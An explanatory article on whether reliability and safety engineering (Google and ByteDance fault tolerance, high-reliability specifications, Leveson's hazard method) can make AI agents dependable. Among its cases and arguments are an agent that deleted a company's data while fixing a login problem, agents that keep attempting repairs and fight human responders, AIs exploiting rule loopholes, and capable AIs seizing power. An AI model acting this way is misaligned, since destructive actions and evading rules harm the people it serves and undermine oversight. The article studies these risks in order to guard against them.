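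Silent failures aren't always rare. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, kept a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs running productively 97% of the time. During those months its system detected 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). About 13% of the detected failures were therefore silent, and others may have gone undetected.

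Engineers can catch a miscalculation by repeating the calculation on another processor, because there is usually one correct result. File storage is even easier to check, since the system only has to return exactly what someone put in. Most agents have no such exact definition of a correct answer, so a difference between two agents' answers doesn't prove that either has failed.

### Shared faults, retries and attackers

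Spare copies protect a system only if they don't fail together. *The Tail at Scale* acknowledges that backup requests work only when whatever slows one server doesn't slow the others at the same time, but it expects such unrelated delays to be common in large systems. Agents that run the same model are much more likely to share a fault.

Google's "queries of death" were a shared fault of this kind. To guard against them, Google's large search systems send each request to one or two servers first, and to thousands more only if the first ones answer normally. This "canary request" adds little delay and limits the damage from a bad search to a few crashed servers. Similarly, a company could give a new type of task to one agent before giving it to 10,000.

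Canary requests work well for searches because a query that triggers the fault crashes nearly every server it reaches, and crashes are obvious. If a misleading instruction to an agent causes harm in one run out of 100, a single trial run has a 99% chance of showing no harm. Even if the trial run does cause harm, it may look like a success.

Retrying is another method that suits servers better than agents. According to Dean, MapReduce, Google's system for dividing a large calculation among many machines, once lost 1,600 of its 1,800 machines and still finished the job. It gave the lost work to the remaining machines. Repeating part of a calculation is harmless because the repeat starts from the same data and the system counts the result only once.

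Google had more trouble when a retry could make the same change twice. Its file system let many programs add records to the same file. If one of the file's three copies didn't receive a record, the program tried again, and the record could appear twice in the other copies. Quinlan, the former technical leader, told McKusick that this had proved "more painful than it was worth". MIT's *GFS FAQ* explains that a system can be designed to detect these duplicates, but that this makes it considerably more complex and considerably slower.

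A shopping agent that crashes after paying creates the same problem, since its replacement may pay again. A payment service can refuse a second payment with the same order number, but the replacement may buy the washing machine from a different shop, under a new order number.

Attackers weaken the comparison further. Dean described working with Google's early machines as "programming with adversarial memory", but those memory faults were accidental, while someone who wants to misuse an agent searches for the error that will do the most damage. Security engineers have always had to deal with attackers, but they can usually repair a specific bug once they find it, whereas retraining a model against one trick may leave it open to a slightly different one.

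### Whether safety engineering transfers to advanced AI

Joshua Achiam, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI developers should learn much more from established engineering. In 2021 he wrote that adopting the safety practices of other professions would be enough to make AI safe, and that rejecting them wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes otherwise smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long, with required behaviours and acceptable error rates for each use of AI.

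*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is an online reply to Achiam by someone who worked at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of the most capable people. Colleagues at the firm built equipment that had to work the first time, including an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and under what conditions. They understood the equipment well enough to predict its performance, and they compared their predictions with detailed measurements from many tests. The instrument worked in the sun's atmosphere, although they couldn't test it there beforehand.

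The essay argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. An AI would be valuable because it, too, could do things nobody had thought of.

A list of prohibitions would be shorter but, according to the essay, no easier to enforce. An AI that reliably follows the spirit of the rules needs only "Don't do bad things," but one that follows only the letter will find loopholes however many pages of rules there are.

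The essay also rejects the idea that developers can rely on trial and error as AI gradually improves. When huge numbers of very capable AIs first have a real opportunity to take power, their situation will be unlike any safe test, and people may not get a second chance. Its author therefore calls the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum, but says nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. A useful specification would probably have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions.

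One reader of the essay noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, which makes Achiam's proposal seem more natural. Another suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability in narrow tasks, as car makers do with vehicles, even if this doesn't solve every problem. The author replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models handle familiar situations more reliably than strange ones.

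A reader who builds reliable computer systems was more hopeful about large numbers of AIs. If 99.9% of them behave well, engineers can use the redundancy and fault tolerance they already use with unreliable machines, which isn't possible with a single AI. This is the best argument for the comparison with software, but it only works if the other 0.1% don't fail together.

The evidence so far gives Achiam some support. Newer models comply better with written specifications, and Anthropic's training on good advice cut harmful behaviour in test dilemmas from 22% to 1%. But that improvement adds little more than one nine of reliability, and no developer can predict a model's failure rate from its design the way an engineer can predict a bridge's strength.

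Established methods transfer better to the systems around an agent than to the agent itself. A payment system that refuses purchases over $500 has an exact specification, and engineers know how to make it work almost every time. Another reader of the essay recommended one such method from Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the 1986 voting experiment. Engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, rather than everything a system should do, then identify and prevent the conditions that make those outcomes possible. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they keep it indoors during thunderstorms. A company can use this method to prevent agents from deleting a database, but not to prevent every kind of bad advice, and the protection lasts only as long as the agents can't find a way around it.

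### Agents that repair other systems

Some engineers now want agents to run the systems that people used to look after. Boris Tane, who has started a company to do this, proposes that agents respond first whenever software breaks and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but also to cause a new kind of accident.

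Hochstein worries that an agent that can't fix a fault will keep trying and make it worse. People who then step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, and they may even have to fight agents that are still attempting repairs. He points out that the unexpected behaviour of complicated control systems has contributed to some of the worst accidents, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He thinks more capable agents won't necessarily be easier to predict, because they may become more complex without becoming more like people.

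This is a forecast, but agents have already done serious damage while trying to repair something. The PocketOS agent, trying to fix a login problem, deleted the company's data with one command, so a person who arrived after the first failed repair would have been too late.

Google's file system also repairs itself without human approval, but it can make only a few kinds of repair. For example, it can make a new copy of a chunk and then delete a damaged one. In the cluster where Ghemawat and colleagues shut down machines, it made at most 91 copies at a time and limited the speed of each, so that repairs wouldn't disrupt normal work. The system also hides deleted files for three days before erasing them, which protects against mistakes.

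A company could put similar limits on agents that maintain its systems. It could allow them to make only reversible repairs, and require them to call a person after two or three failed attempts and stop completely when that person takes over. The agents would then leave the most unusual faults to people, as Tane intends. But those people would have had little practice, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation.
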